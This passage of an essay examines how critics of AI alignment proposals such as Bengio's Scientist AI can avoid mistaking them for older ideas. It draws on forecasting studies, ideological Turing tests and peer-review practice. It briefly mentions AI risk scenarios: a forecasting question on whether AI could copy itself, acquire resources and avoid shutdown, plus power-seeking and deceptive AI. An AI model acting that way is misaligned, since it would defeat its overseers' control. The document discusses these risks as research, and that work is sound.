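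Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

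The researchers asked both groups to propose cruxes as questions, most of which would have answers by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would then think about the risk of catastrophe. The researchers used these estimates to calculate a "value of information", which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer, and a "value of discrimination", which measures how much closer together or further apart the answer would bring two people's views.

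One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

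In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger explained why the effect was so small. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. Without the finding, their estimate would fall to about 0.09%. Averaged over the two outcomes, the expected size of the change was roughly 0.02 percentage points.

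The groups also tended to care about different questions. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. This is the lopsidedness that Lewis described, so answering one group's questions would often not change the other group's views. One highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

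Views hardly moved during the study. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Some of that movement had other causes, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics and concerned participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain their disagreement. Both groups also thought that AI would probably be able to outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. They differed more on timing and on how to reason about the future. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping events in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Sceptics tended to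 assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments.

More time might have helped, but Karger saw no evidence that people who spent 1,000 hours would have agreed. Researchers who study a question together with their opponents don't usually convert one another either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done this. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that it classed as complicated.

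Most of the 2023 study's questions will not resolve until 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have scored any that resolved sooner. It has scored questions from an earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. So far, short-term accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100.

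The study is good evidence that intelligent people can understand one another, find the best cruxes they can and still disagree about AI risk. It did not test whether people can tell when a proposal repeats an older idea. The 5% figure also depends on participants' guesses about how they would react to news they had not yet received.

A reviewer can still use the scoring to decide what to investigate. Suppose the reviewer gives Scientist AI a 30% chance of deserving large-scale funding and thinks it 20% likely that the agent keeps the guarantee. If learning that the agent keeps it would raise the 30% to 70%, and learning that it doesn't would lower it to 20%, the estimate would move by 16 percentage points on average. Suppose the reviewer also thinks it 50% likely that LawZero will finish its labelling method within two years, and that learning the answer would move the estimate only to 35%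 or 25%, an average of 5 points. The claim about agents is then the better one to raise with Bengio first.

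## Testing whether a critic can pass as a supporter

A critic looking for cruxes has to guess why supporters believe in a proposal, and can easily guess wrong without noticing. In an ideological Turing test (ITT), the critic writes as if they supported the proposal, and real supporters try to tell the critic's text from one of their own. The judges don't know which text is the critic's, so they can't go easy on it out of politeness, as authors might when checking a summary they know a critic wrote.

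### Caplan's original design

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in a blog post for Econlib (June 2011). Paul Krugman, another economist, had told an interviewer that liberals could explain what conservatives think but that conservatives couldn't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted that this was true of people with doctorates. He suggested finding out with a variation on Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person. Caplan would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters, but Krugman didn't accept.

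A week later, in another Econlib post (2011), Caplan listed the questions most likely to expose him. He didn't follow the news, couldn't imitate political moods he had never felt, and didn't know the current slang. He also expected to get carried away when asked for arguments, and to defend points that real supporters take for granted. A reader objected that the test was beginning to measure acting more than understanding. The objection seems right about news and slang, but what people take for granted is part of their view. For example, someone explaining Scientist AI to a colleague at LawZero would probably not spend a paragraph on whether advanced AI could be dangerous.

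### Adapting the test to an alignment proposal

Caplan's chat room would be hard to arrange for a proposal with few supporters. A smaller version could work like this:

1. A neutral organiser recruits supporters of the proposal and confirms that they really support it.
2. The organiser writes the questions with help from a supporter who will neither write an entry nor judge one.
3. The critic and a supporter each answer the questions, within the same word limit.
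4. The organiser removes names, personal stories and distinctive formatting, but leaves the reasoning alone.
5. Other supporters each read both entries without conferring, send each writer a follow-up question, and pick the entry they think the critic wrote. They also explain why.
6. The organiser counts the correct picks and shows the critic the explanations.

The authors of the proposal would make better judges than writers, because their colleagues might recognise their phrasing.

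The questions matter more than anything else in the design. If the critic may have made a false match, at least one question should ask about the difference from the older idea, and another should ask what supporters worry about. For Scientist AI, the organiser might use these:

- How does Scientist AI differ from tool AI, and why does the difference matter for safety?
- Which objection to Scientist AI worries you most?
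- Users rate each answer for clarity, and a developer wants to train the predictor on their ratings. Would you allow it?

A critic who thinks Scientist AI is safe because it can't act would probably answer the first question by praising that inability. On the second, the critic might say the danger is that somebody will turn the predictor into an agent. A well-informed supporter knows that Bengio plans to do this, and is more likely to worry about whether the agent would stay safe or whether dangerous predictors are as rare as the theorem requires.

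The clarity question is the hardest to answer from memory. A supporter who understands consequence-invariance should refuse to train the system on ratings, because the ratings depend on what happens after people read its answers. The training seems harmless to someone who cares only about what the system can do, since a clearer answer gives it no new powers.

Blinding takes some care. After Caplan's first post, several people published attempts under their own names, and a reader of Econlib (2011) pointed out that these weren't really Turing tests, because everyone knew what the writers believed. Personal details can also sway judges. In a test on religion, one judge trusted an entry because its writer mentioned having been in seminary, and the judge didn't think an atheist would dare to invent that. Organisers can cut such details from every entry, since they don't show how well the writer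 understands the position.

### How often people pass

The largest experiment suggests that passing can be easy. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History, describes a study that the psychologist Adam Mastroianni ran with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols. They asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party. Half wrote about their own party and half pretended to belong to the other, with a bonus for anyone who convinced most readers. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, earning up to $4 for accuracy.

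Readers from both parties did no better than chance at picking out fake members of their own party. They were no more accurate when they felt confident, and writers couldn't predict how convincing their own statements would be. Strong partisans faked as well as moderates did. But one computer model classified about 70% of the statements correctly, and a later one did better still, so the real and fake statements did differ.

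The experiment doesn't quite support Mastroianni's conclusion that each party seems to understand the other about as well as it understands itself, because most Americans hear both parties' slogans constantly and a writer can fill 100 words with them. Readers of Experimental History complained that nobody could ask the writers questions. One suggested a stricter version, in which a Democrat posing as a Republican earns $10 for each Republican who believes the statement and loses $10 for each Democrat who does. To earn anything, the writer would have to know something about Republicans that most Democrats don't. An organiser could likewise show the entries to other critics as well as to supporters. If the critics believe an entry and the supporters don't, its writer has probably reproduced the critics' shared caricature of the proposal.

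Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, defined passing differently. They asked 600 people in Britain to give three reasons for their own position on Brexit, veganism or Covid-19 vaccines, and three that someone on the other side might give. An imitated reason passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as with reasons from their own side. Petrova (2026) reports in *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility* that 54% of the imitated reasons passed on vaccines, 64% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

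The researchers put every argument into the first person and removed sarcasm to keep the judges from knowing who had written what. This may also have helped some of the imitators. For example, changing "They think the vaccine will track them" to "I think the vaccine will track me" removes the contempt for the people who believe it.

People who said they often discussed the topic with opponents were no more likely to pass. On veganism, those who reported doing the most research did worse on some measures. So critics who have spent many hours reading about a proposal should not assume that they could pass as supporters.

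Not every study has found that people imitate their opponents well. Mastroianni mentions one by Mike Yeomans in which people were poor at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, and suggests that the result may depend on the topic. Alignment proposals are probably more like Obamacare than like party membership, since few people learn the details without trying.

The blogger Leah Libresco ran tests with Christians and atheists from 2011 to 2013. Her results are more useful for designing a test than for estimating how often people pass. Participants answered her questions honestly for their own side and posed as members of the other. Libresco explains in *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* that the Christians did much better in the first year because her questions for real and pretended atheists were dull and the answers were easy to guess. One Catholic did very well as a fake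 atheist partly because many atheist judges couldn't imagine a Christian enjoying a particular webcomic. For the second year she wrote stranger questions and got more varied answers, and several atheists then accused one another of being fakes.

Caplan was a judge in the first year. He took references to obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist, and long discussions of the problem of evil as a sign of a Christian in disguise, because he had rarely heard atheists emphasize it. But he wrote in Bet On It's *Judge the Religious Turing Test* that he wasn't more than 80% sure of any answer.

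Libresco also had trouble keeping her judges. She counted only votes from members of the group that the writers were imitating, and in 2012 she gave each entry its own survey. She reported in Patheos' *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012) that votes fell steeply from the early entries to the later ones. In the first year, a reader of Econlib (2011) had complained that 15 participants were too many to keep apart.

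Nobody appears to have published an ideological Turing test on AI risk or on any alignment proposal. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest when it found that people who disagreed about AI risk could summarise one another's arguments well. But summarising a view well is easier than writing something its supporters would think another supporter wrote, so this finding doesn't show how many critics of Scientist AI would pass.

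### Whether the test reduces hostility

In the British study, people who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, irrational or immoral. They may have passed because they already respected their opponents and listened to them more carefully, so the result doesn't show that passing made them more tolerant.

*The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, December 2025) reports a University of Michigan experiment designed to measure change in its participants. The 203 participants, mostly students, argued about issues such as abortion law, either in a written statement or in an anonymous text debate. Some defended their own side and others the opposite side. Three judges then decided who had the better argument and who was pretending, and participants earned more if the judges both preferred their argument and thought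 it sincere.

Those who wrote for the other side felt 0.45 standard deviations warmer towards their opponents straight afterwards, but the researchers could no longer detect this effect two to six weeks later. Those who debated for the other side felt 0.26 standard deviations warmer at first and 0.37 at the follow-up. This is weak evidence that debating works better than writing, because only 52 people were in the writing sessions and the researchers held all the debates first instead of randomly assigning people to a format.

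Participants who convinced the judges did not warm to their opponents more than the rest did. This may be because trying to pass matters more than succeeding. But a panel of three judges is also unreliable. If the judges were only guessing, at least two of the three would call a perfect imitation fake half the time, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest link between passing and warmth.

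The most important result for a critic is that people who wrote for the other side also moved towards its position, by 0.91 standard deviations immediately and 0.73 at the follow-up. A critic who spends an afternoon writing in favour of Scientist AI might likewise come to favour it without learning anything new about it. The critic should record a verdict before starting and, if it changes, name the argument that changed it.

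### How many judges a test needs

Suppose 12 supporters each read one entry by the critic and one by a real supporter, then pick the one they think is fake. If they can't tell the entries apart, each has an even chance of being right, and there are 4,096 equally likely patterns of right and wrong picks. Of these patterns, 66 have exactly ten correct picks, 12 have exactly 11, and one has all 12. The chance of ten or more correct picks by luck is therefore 79/4,096, or about 2%. An organiser who wanted strong evidence before failing a critic could reasonably require at least ten correct picks.

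This rule would let most impostors through. If supporters can really detect the critic 70% of the time, the chance that at least ten of the 12 are right is

66 × 0.7<sup>10</sup> × 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 12 × 0.7<sup>11</sup> × 0.3 + 0.7<sup>12</sup> ≈ 25%

A critic whom supporters can usually spot would therefore pass three times out of four. By lowering the threshold to eight, the organiser would catch this critic about 72% of the time, but would also fail 19% of perfect imitators, whose entries nobody can tell from a supporter's. With 50 judges and a threshold of 33, the organiser would catch the critic 78% of the time and wrongly fail fewer than 2% of perfect imitators.

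Few alignment proposals have 50 supporters who know the details and have an hour to spare. Each vote is more informative in Caplan's line-up of six, because a judge who guesses has a one in six chance of being right, and six or more correct votes out of 12 would occur by luck less than 1% of the time. But the line-up still needs 17 supporters, five to write the genuine entries and 12 to judge, and only 16 people wrote the 2026 paper on Scientist AI.

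Twelve judges who each read four pairs of entries provide less evidence than 48 judges who each read one, because a judge who notices that a critic overuses "arguably" will notice it again in the next pair. The calculation also assumes that the supporter's entry is typical. If it is oddly written, all 12 judges may pick it as the fake, and the critic will pass for that reason.

A research group with five or six judges should therefore give the explanations far more weight than the score. If even one judge writes "no supporter would say that it's safe because it can't act", the critic learns which argument they wrongly attributed to supporters. Judges could also rate how far they agree with each sentence, much as in the British study, to show where the entry went wrong.

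### How a pass can mislead

The economist Noah Smith thought that people could pass an ITT without understanding anything. On his blog Noahpinion (2014), he imagined being asked why everyone must accept the axiom that "humans act", a starting point of Austrian economics. He copied an answer from an Austrian institute's website, admitted that it made no sense to him, and bet that with some rewording it would beat an answer from a real believer who had studied the website less carefully. He argued that ideologies have a limited stock of questions and answers that anyone can memorise.

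A critic could prepare for the question about tool AI in the same way, by paraphrasing LawZero's website. A new case like the clarity ratings, or a follow-up question, is harder to prepare for. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, wanted an ITT to measure whether someone can correctly describe another person's beliefs and reasoning, not whether they can imitate that person's jargon. Organisers can tell judges to ignore jargon, but judges who are trying to catch a fake will use whatever clues they find.

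Language models have made the problem much worse, because a critic can now give one the proposal and ask for 600 words in a supporter's voice. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), a study published by Google DeepMind, people judging whether a human or a language model had written the justification for a choice did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. PsyPost describes another study in which voters found AI-generated debate answers more authentic than politicians' real ones. A determined critic could even train a model on supporters' posts, as Pazzaglia (2025) did with polarised social media comments in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*. If the model writes the entry, a pass doesn't show what the critic understands. The organiser can guard against this by having participants type into an anonymous chat during a supervised session, as the Michigan experiment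 did.

Judges can also share the critic's mistake. A critic who mistook CIRL for an algorithm might have passed easily with judges from Stuart Russell's research centre who had made the same mistake, but Hadfield-Menell would still have rejected the entry. A pass shows that the critic understands the proposal as the judges do, so the organiser should choose judges who know its current version.

Failing the test can also mislead, because even real supporters can do badly. In a test about social justice activism, a blogger who supports it wrote an entry posing as an opponent, and 75% of readers believed it. Amptoons' *Intellectual Turing Test Results* reports that the same blogger's honest entry tied for least believable among those by real supporters, perhaps because it was short and hurried. A liberal Christian in one of Libresco's tests also did badly with an honest answer, because judges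 associated liberal views with atheism. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander concluded that honest writers have a reason to sound more typical than they are. If they did, impostors would only have to imitate a stereotype, which is easier than imitating a person.

### Passing the test or improving the argument

Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of an argument you can construct, even if nobody has put it forward. Many people consider this the generous way to treat an opponent, but writers on LessWrong disagree about whether steelmanning or the Ideological Turing Test (ITT) should be the normal practice.

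Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) argues that people in a disagreement should mostly try to learn about the subject, pass each other's Ideological Turing Tests (ITTs) and look for cruxes. What a person believes is a question of fact, and a critic who replaces a belief with a better one makes that fact harder to see. Bensinger quotes Karnofsky, who wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky, who had argued with Karnofsky about tool AI five years earlier, agreed. Yudkowsky allowed that a critic might offer a steelman to reveal their own assumptions, but said the critic should then be ready to hear that the original argument matters for a later step.

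Zack M. Davis took the opposite view in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). An ITT measures how well someone can model another person's beliefs, but Davis usually cares more about whether the beliefs are true. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think he should spend time learning to. He also doesn't want people to pass his ITT before they criticise him, because he would then hear about fewer of his mistakes. If a criticism of his ideas is flawed, he would rather repair it and answer the repaired version, because he might learn something from it. Programmers do this with suggested changes to their code so routinely that they have no name for it.

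Davis accepts that some people who think they are steelmanning produce a worse argument than the original, and he recommends the ITT as a remedy. Bensinger calls steelmanning useful for thinking of new ideas. Commenters on Davis's post suggested that the two skills have different uses. One thought that passing an ITT helps most with persuading or cooperating with a particular person, and that steelmanning is better for working out whether a position is true.

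This test seems the best way to check whether a critic has mistaken a new alignment proposal for an older idea. Whether Scientist AI is the same idea as tool AI depends on what Bengio and his co-authors actually propose, and steelmanning can easily give the wrong answer. Suppose a critic thinks that building agents from the predictor is reckless and generously leaves that part out. This creates a false match, because the remaining system only answers questions and is much closer to tool AI than anything Bengio now plans.

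Steelmanning is more useful once the critic knows what the proposal is and wants to know whether it could work. LawZero's researchers already know that their labelling method is unfinished, so a reviewer who only points this out tells them nothing new. If the reviewer designs the best labelling method they can think of and it still fails, the researchers have a reason to doubt the whole approach. The review should say that the method is the reviewer's own. Davis is also right that critics shouldn't have to earn permission to speak, since a mathematician who finds an error in the proof of the safety bound should report it even if nobody at LawZero would take them for a supporter.

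## What review venues ask for and what reviewers do

Conference reviewers already do part of the first check. The organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new research journal for AI alignment, point out that many machine learning conferences require reviewers to summarise a paper before they criticise it. But writing a summary is easier than writing one that the paper's authors accept. Authors normally receive the summary together with the criticisms and the score, and by then the reviewer has a verdict to defend. A reviewer can also summarise a paper accurately and still be wrong about how it relates to earlier work.

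### The rule about "not novel"

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main natural language processing conferences, has a rule about that second mistake. In 2021 it gave reviewers a list of 14 shortcuts they should not use to dismiss a paper, which it called "lazy thinking". One is the complaint that the results are not novel, about which the guidance states, "Such broad claims need to be backed up with references."

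According to related entries, a reviewer who finds a result unsurprising may be judging with hindsight, and one who thinks the authors should have done something else may only mean that the reviewer would have written a different paper. Very original papers tend to be harder to publish, according to the list, because reviewers can be too conservative.

Suppose a reviewer of the 2026 Scientist AI paper writes, "This is tool AI again." To follow the rule, the reviewer would have to cite a source, perhaps Karnofsky's 2012 essay. The authors and the other reviewers could then compare the two texts. But the reviewer could cite the essay and still overlook the difference in training, because a reference doesn't show which parts of the new paper repeat the older idea or whether the old objection still applies.

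All 14 entries on the list are about criticism. A reviewer who praises a paper as original doesn't have to say what they compared it with, so the list does nothing to prevent reviewers from overlooking an older version of the same idea.

### How often reviewers break it

*LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies these shortcuts in 684 reviews of 476 papers from ACL Rolling Review's 2022 records. GPT-4 searched the weaknesses section of each review and picked out 1,776 passages that might show lazy thinking. Two doctoral students with reviewing experience labelled 500 of these, and a more senior researcher settled their disagreements. A language model trained on those labels then labelled the remaining 1,276.

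The students often disagreed about which shortcut a passage contained. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With ACL Rolling Review's own wording, kappa was 0.31. Fuller descriptions raised it to 0.38, and an example of each shortcut raised it to 0.52, although that round used new passages. A new group of students improved similarly, from 0.32 to 0.48. Reviewers who want to follow the rule may therefore find it hard to tell when they are breaking it, and examples probably help them more than definitions.

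Requests for extra experiments were most common, followed by unsupported complaints about novelty and complaints about language errors. Most of the passages were one sentence long. For instance, one reviewer called a paper "rather incremental" and said it was not an eye-opener, but named no similar earlier work.

These counts don't show what share of reviews contain an unsupported complaint about novelty, because GPT-4 had selected passages that already looked suspicious. Three people checked 100 of GPT-4's passages and judged about 74% to be lazy thinking. If that rate held for all 1,776, there would be about 1,300 such passages across all the shortcuts, or roughly two per review. The true number could be higher, because GPT-4 may have missed some.

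According to the ACL 2023 conference's report, these shortcuts made up 24.3% of the problems that authors raised about their reviews. The figure covers all the shortcuts, not just the one about novelty, and it doesn't show what share of reviews had them. It is also weak evidence of how often authors feel misunderstood, because a reviewer who reads a paper carefully, takes it for an older idea and cites a source for the match can be wrong without having been lazy.

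Purkayastha and colleagues then tested whether pointing out the shortcuts leads to better reviews. Two pairs of doctoral students rewrote the same 50 reviews using the ACL guidelines, and one pair also saw labels marking the lazy passages. Judges preferred the rewrites by the pair with labels to the originals in 85% of comparisons, both for giving authors useful advice and for justifying the criticisms. This is not very surprising, because most people could improve a review by rewriting it with the guidelines beside them.

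When judges compared the two pairs' rewrites, on both measures they preferred the versions written with labels 70% of the time and those written without labels 25% of the time. Students who had only the guidelines often softened a complaint by moving it from the weaknesses to the comments, but didn't supply the missing reasons.

So specific feedback seems to help more than general rules. But each group had only two people, so part of the difference may come from the reviewers' individual skill. The judges also assessed whether a complaint came with reasons, not whether those reasons were correct, so a complaint that wrongly matched a proposal to an older idea could have scored well if it had good references.

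### Where authors and reviewers look for novelty

Authors and reviewers may also disagree because they look for novelty in different parts of the work. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, compared 15,328 papers published in *Nature Communications* between 2016 and 2021 with their public reviews. They used a language model to find sentences where authors promoted their contributions and to sort these into new theory, methods and results. They also used word lists and a second model to find 38,561 sentences where reviewers commented on novelty.

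About 87% of the papers advertised new results, 38% new theory and 30% new methods. Of the sentences in reviews that addressed one of these, 50% were about results, 28% about methods and 22% about theory. The first figures count papers and the second count sentences, so they don't show that reviewers care less about results than authors do. But authors mentioned theory more often than methods, and reviewers did the reverse.

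Reviewers can mistake a new alignment proposal for an older idea if they consider only what the system does. Scientist AI, for example, will probably remind them of oracle AI or tool AI, but most of what is new about it is how people would train it. Reviewers are more likely to notice the difference if they also examine the training.

Yang and Zhang also estimated how novel each paper was from its references, treating unusual combinations of journals as a sign of new ideas. For papers in the middle of this scale, reviewers disagreed more about novelty when the introduction used more promotional words. The link was weak for the most and least novel papers. They attribute this to reviewers relying on the authors' wording when the evidence is ambiguous. That is plausible, but their measure of disagreement is crude. A reviewer who never mentioned novelty scored 0 and one who made a single strongly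 favourable comment about it scored 2, so two reviewers could count as disagreeing just because one of them didn't mention it.

Yang and Zhang found that promotional language was associated with better reviewer comments only among the most novel third of papers, where their statistical model explained just over 1% of the variation. They found no significant effect in either direction for less novel papers, although they conclude that heavy promotion backfires for them. An author who expects reviewers to confuse a proposal with an older idea will probably gain little by calling the proposal "unprecedented". Naming the older idea and explaining how the proposal differs gives reviewers a specific claim to check.

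The study's more serious limitation for anyone interested in false matches is that it includes only papers *Nature Communications* had accepted. Reviewers rejected a claim of novelty outright for only 0.8% of the papers that advertised new results. If reviewers wrongly dismissed other papers as old and the journal turned them down, those papers are missing from the data.

### Correcting a review before the authors see it

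In 2025, ICLR, a large machine learning conference, tried to correct reviews before they reached the authors. According to the Alignment Journal, an automated "review feedback agent" scanned more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews for vague comments, unprofessional language and concerns that the paper had already addressed, then sent the reviewers private suggestions.

The suggestions were optional, but 27% of the reviewers who received them revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions in total. In blind comparisons, people preferred the revised review to the original 89% of the time. Reviewers in the feedback group also wrote longer and more substantive comments in later discussions with authors.

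Checking whether a paper already answers a concern is similar to checking whether a critic has mistaken its proposal for an older idea. Suppose a reviewer objects that the Scientist AI paper overlooks that people could build agents from its predictor. A program could find the passage that discusses this, and the reviewer could then drop the objection or argue that the paper's answer fails. The ICLR figures don't show how many revisions corrected a misreading and how many only made the wording clearer or more polite.

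AI reviewers seem to be less reliable on novelty itself. AAAI, another AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions to its 2026 meeting one AI-written review, clearly labelled and without a score. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, and the AI was especially good at finding technical errors. But it was weak at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said it had changed their evaluation. Newer models may do better, but for now a reviewer who asks an AI whether a proposal is an older idea should also ask it to quote the matching passages, and then read them.

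A 2025 proposal by Kim and colleagues comes closer to the restatement procedure. Authors would first see only the reviewer's summary, the strengths and any clarifying questions, and would rate how well the reviewer understood the paper before seeing the weaknesses and scores.

Kim and colleagues wanted to stop authors from taking revenge for a bad score. Their design would also measure how often authors think reviewers have misunderstood them, before a disappointing verdict could influence their answers. But it would correct misunderstandings only if authors could reply to the summary as well as rate it. The Alignment Journal's organisers call the idea intriguing but doubt it is worth the extra work for a new journal.

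### The Alignment Journal

The organisers of the Alignment Journal expect to let reviewers ask authors clarifying questions before submitting a first full report, so that nobody writes a long report based on a misconception. They hope such questions will be rare, because a reviewer who needs to ask has probably found a problem with the paper's explanation.

This rule will miss some misunderstandings. A reviewer who believes that Scientist AI is tool AI may find the paper easy to follow and so see no reason to ask anything. Editors could catch more of these mistakes by requiring every reviewer who thinks a paper repeats earlier work to ask one question, such as "I take this to be the same idea as Karnofsky's tool AI. What have I missed?"

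The journal's more unusual plan is to publish two abstracts with each accepted paper, one by the authors and one by a reviewer. The reviewer's abstract summarises the paper, gives its strengths, weaknesses and caveats, relates it to earlier work and suggests who should read it. Authors do not have to endorse it. If they object to something, the editors would try hard to find wording that both sides could accept. If that fails, the authors can withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes nothing.

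The organisers have already tried reviewer abstracts in ODYSSEY, the proceedings of a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on the mathematics of alignment. They suggested 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to describe a paper's deficiencies instead of calling it weak. One anonymous reviewer wrote that a theorem about random neural networks was "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one, and explained that the paper's main conjecture extended an earlier one about Boolean circuits. Another reviewer, Rif Saurous, noted that earlier work on how general abilities emerge as AI systems grow had treated each task as either learned or not learned, whereas the model in the paper he reviewed treated each as a regression problem.

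Both reviewers named the earlier work and explained what had changed, which the bare complaint "not novel" leaves out. Part of a reviewer abstract for the 2026 Scientist AI paper might read:

> People would use this predictor for information, like the "tool AI" that Karnofsky proposed in 2012. Karnofsky assumed that a tool has no goals. Bengio and colleagues give a training rule meant to prevent goals, and prove a limit on the chance of getting a dangerous predictor. The limit is reassuring only if two quantities are small, and nobody can yet compute either directly. The limit also does not cover agents built from the predictor, so the old objection that people will turn tools into agents still needs an answer.

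A reader of this text would learn that the match is partly right. The authors could dispute any sentence in it, and the reviewer would then know which passage to reread.

At ODYSSEY, reviewers could earn $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the abstract. Papers received an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, and the total came to about $850 per paper. The journal expects to pay more, roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one draft schedule, a standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review delivered two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the reviewer abstract.

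The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but report very little conflict. They wrote this before paying the reviewers or surveying the participants. They also noticed that reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to respond after the conference. This could be a problem, because an author's reply is often what reveals a misreading.

The lack of conflict is encouraging but to be expected. The reviewers were writing about papers that had already been accepted, which gave authors good reason not to argue over a paragraph. Their consent is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than a list of corrections would be. When a paper is rejected because a reviewer mistook it for an older idea, it gets no reviewer abstract, so other readers never see the mistake.

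When the Alignment Journal announced its editors in 2026, it was soliciting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. One of its senior editors, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had spent years telling critics that CIRL was not meant to solve alignment.

The journal judges papers on whether they are correct, whether they improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and whether at least some alignment researchers should read them now. It does not strictly require novelty, and will accept work that combines or translates existing ideas if it meets these standards. Showing that a paper repeats an older idea is therefore not by itself a reason to reject it. This policy is sensible because it makes reviewers judge whether the idea is old separately from whether the paper is good.

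But many of the proposals critics argue about will never reach the journal's reviewers, because it will normally turn away agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. The 2026 Scientist AI paper, which has a theorem, seems to be within the journal's scope, but Bengio's 2023 blog post probably is not.

### Nate Soares's review of a dozen plans

Most blog posts get their criticism from other posts and from comments, where no editor asks for a summary or checks it. Critics who want the authors to see a summary have to arrange that themselves. In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed about a dozen alignment plans in a single post and recorded how far he had got in showing the authors his summaries.

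He wanted to know whether each plan dealt with what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. For most plans, he wrote a dialogue between himself and an imaginary version of the researcher. He concluded that most of the plans either assumed this problem away or tried to avoid it.

Soares acknowledged this method's weakness. "I'm probably misunderstanding the various proposals in important ways," he wrote, and he apologised for not engaging with their authors in more depth first. He had shown a few of the dialogues to the people concerned, but this delayed the post, so he didn't share most of the others.

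The apology warned readers that some of the summaries were wrong but didn't help them find out which ones. Readers could not always check a summary against a text, because Soares based several on private conversations. He used Ryan Greenblatt as the representative of a plan for eliciting latent knowledge, in which developers train a second system to report the first one's knowledge. Paul Christiano developed the idea, but Soares explained that Christiano had been on holiday the last time Soares tried to understand it.

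The first plan Soares discusses in his post is Owen Cotton-Barratt's. He has an imaginary Cotton-Barratt suggest training AIs to be truthful and then asking them whether they are plotting to deceive anyone. Soares replies that this amounts to wishing the hard problems were already solved, and later uses it as his example of a plan that completely misses the problem.

The real Cotton-Barratt answered on the Effective Altruism Forum that his work on truthful AI was never an attempt to solve the hard part of alignment. He hoped it would help society handle difficult challenges better and attract talented people who might learn something useful for alignment. He called using a truthful AI to help align itself "more a hypothetical sideshow than a real plan". He accepted that Soares could criticise him for choosing not to work on the hard part, but denied that he had missed the point.

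Soares had already argued with Cotton-Barratt about this in person, yet still misunderstood what the project was for. People arguing about one point may never discuss the purpose of the work. Cotton-Barratt could have made the same correction before publication if Soares had sent him the dialogue and asked what was wrong with it. Soares might still have made a different criticism, that the project was a distraction from more urgent work.

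Soares combined Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah into one imaginary speaker, whom he called a fairly straw version of someone with their technical intuitions. One of the two replied that he basically agreed with the main finding, since the plans he considered did not engage much with a sharp left turn, mostly because he thought one was unlikely. He also said he cared a lot about whether he was right about that, so his reply turned a complaint about his plans into a crux.

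Soares also matches proposals to each other in the post. He argues that if the second system in the latent-knowledge plan goes through a sharp left turn along with the first, the developers are basically back to the truthful AI proposal, because they have to keep the second system honest. He may be wrong about how AI will develop, but he says when the two plans become the same and which problem they then share. A supporter can answer him by disputing the condition, whereas a bare remark that one plan is really another is much harder to answer.

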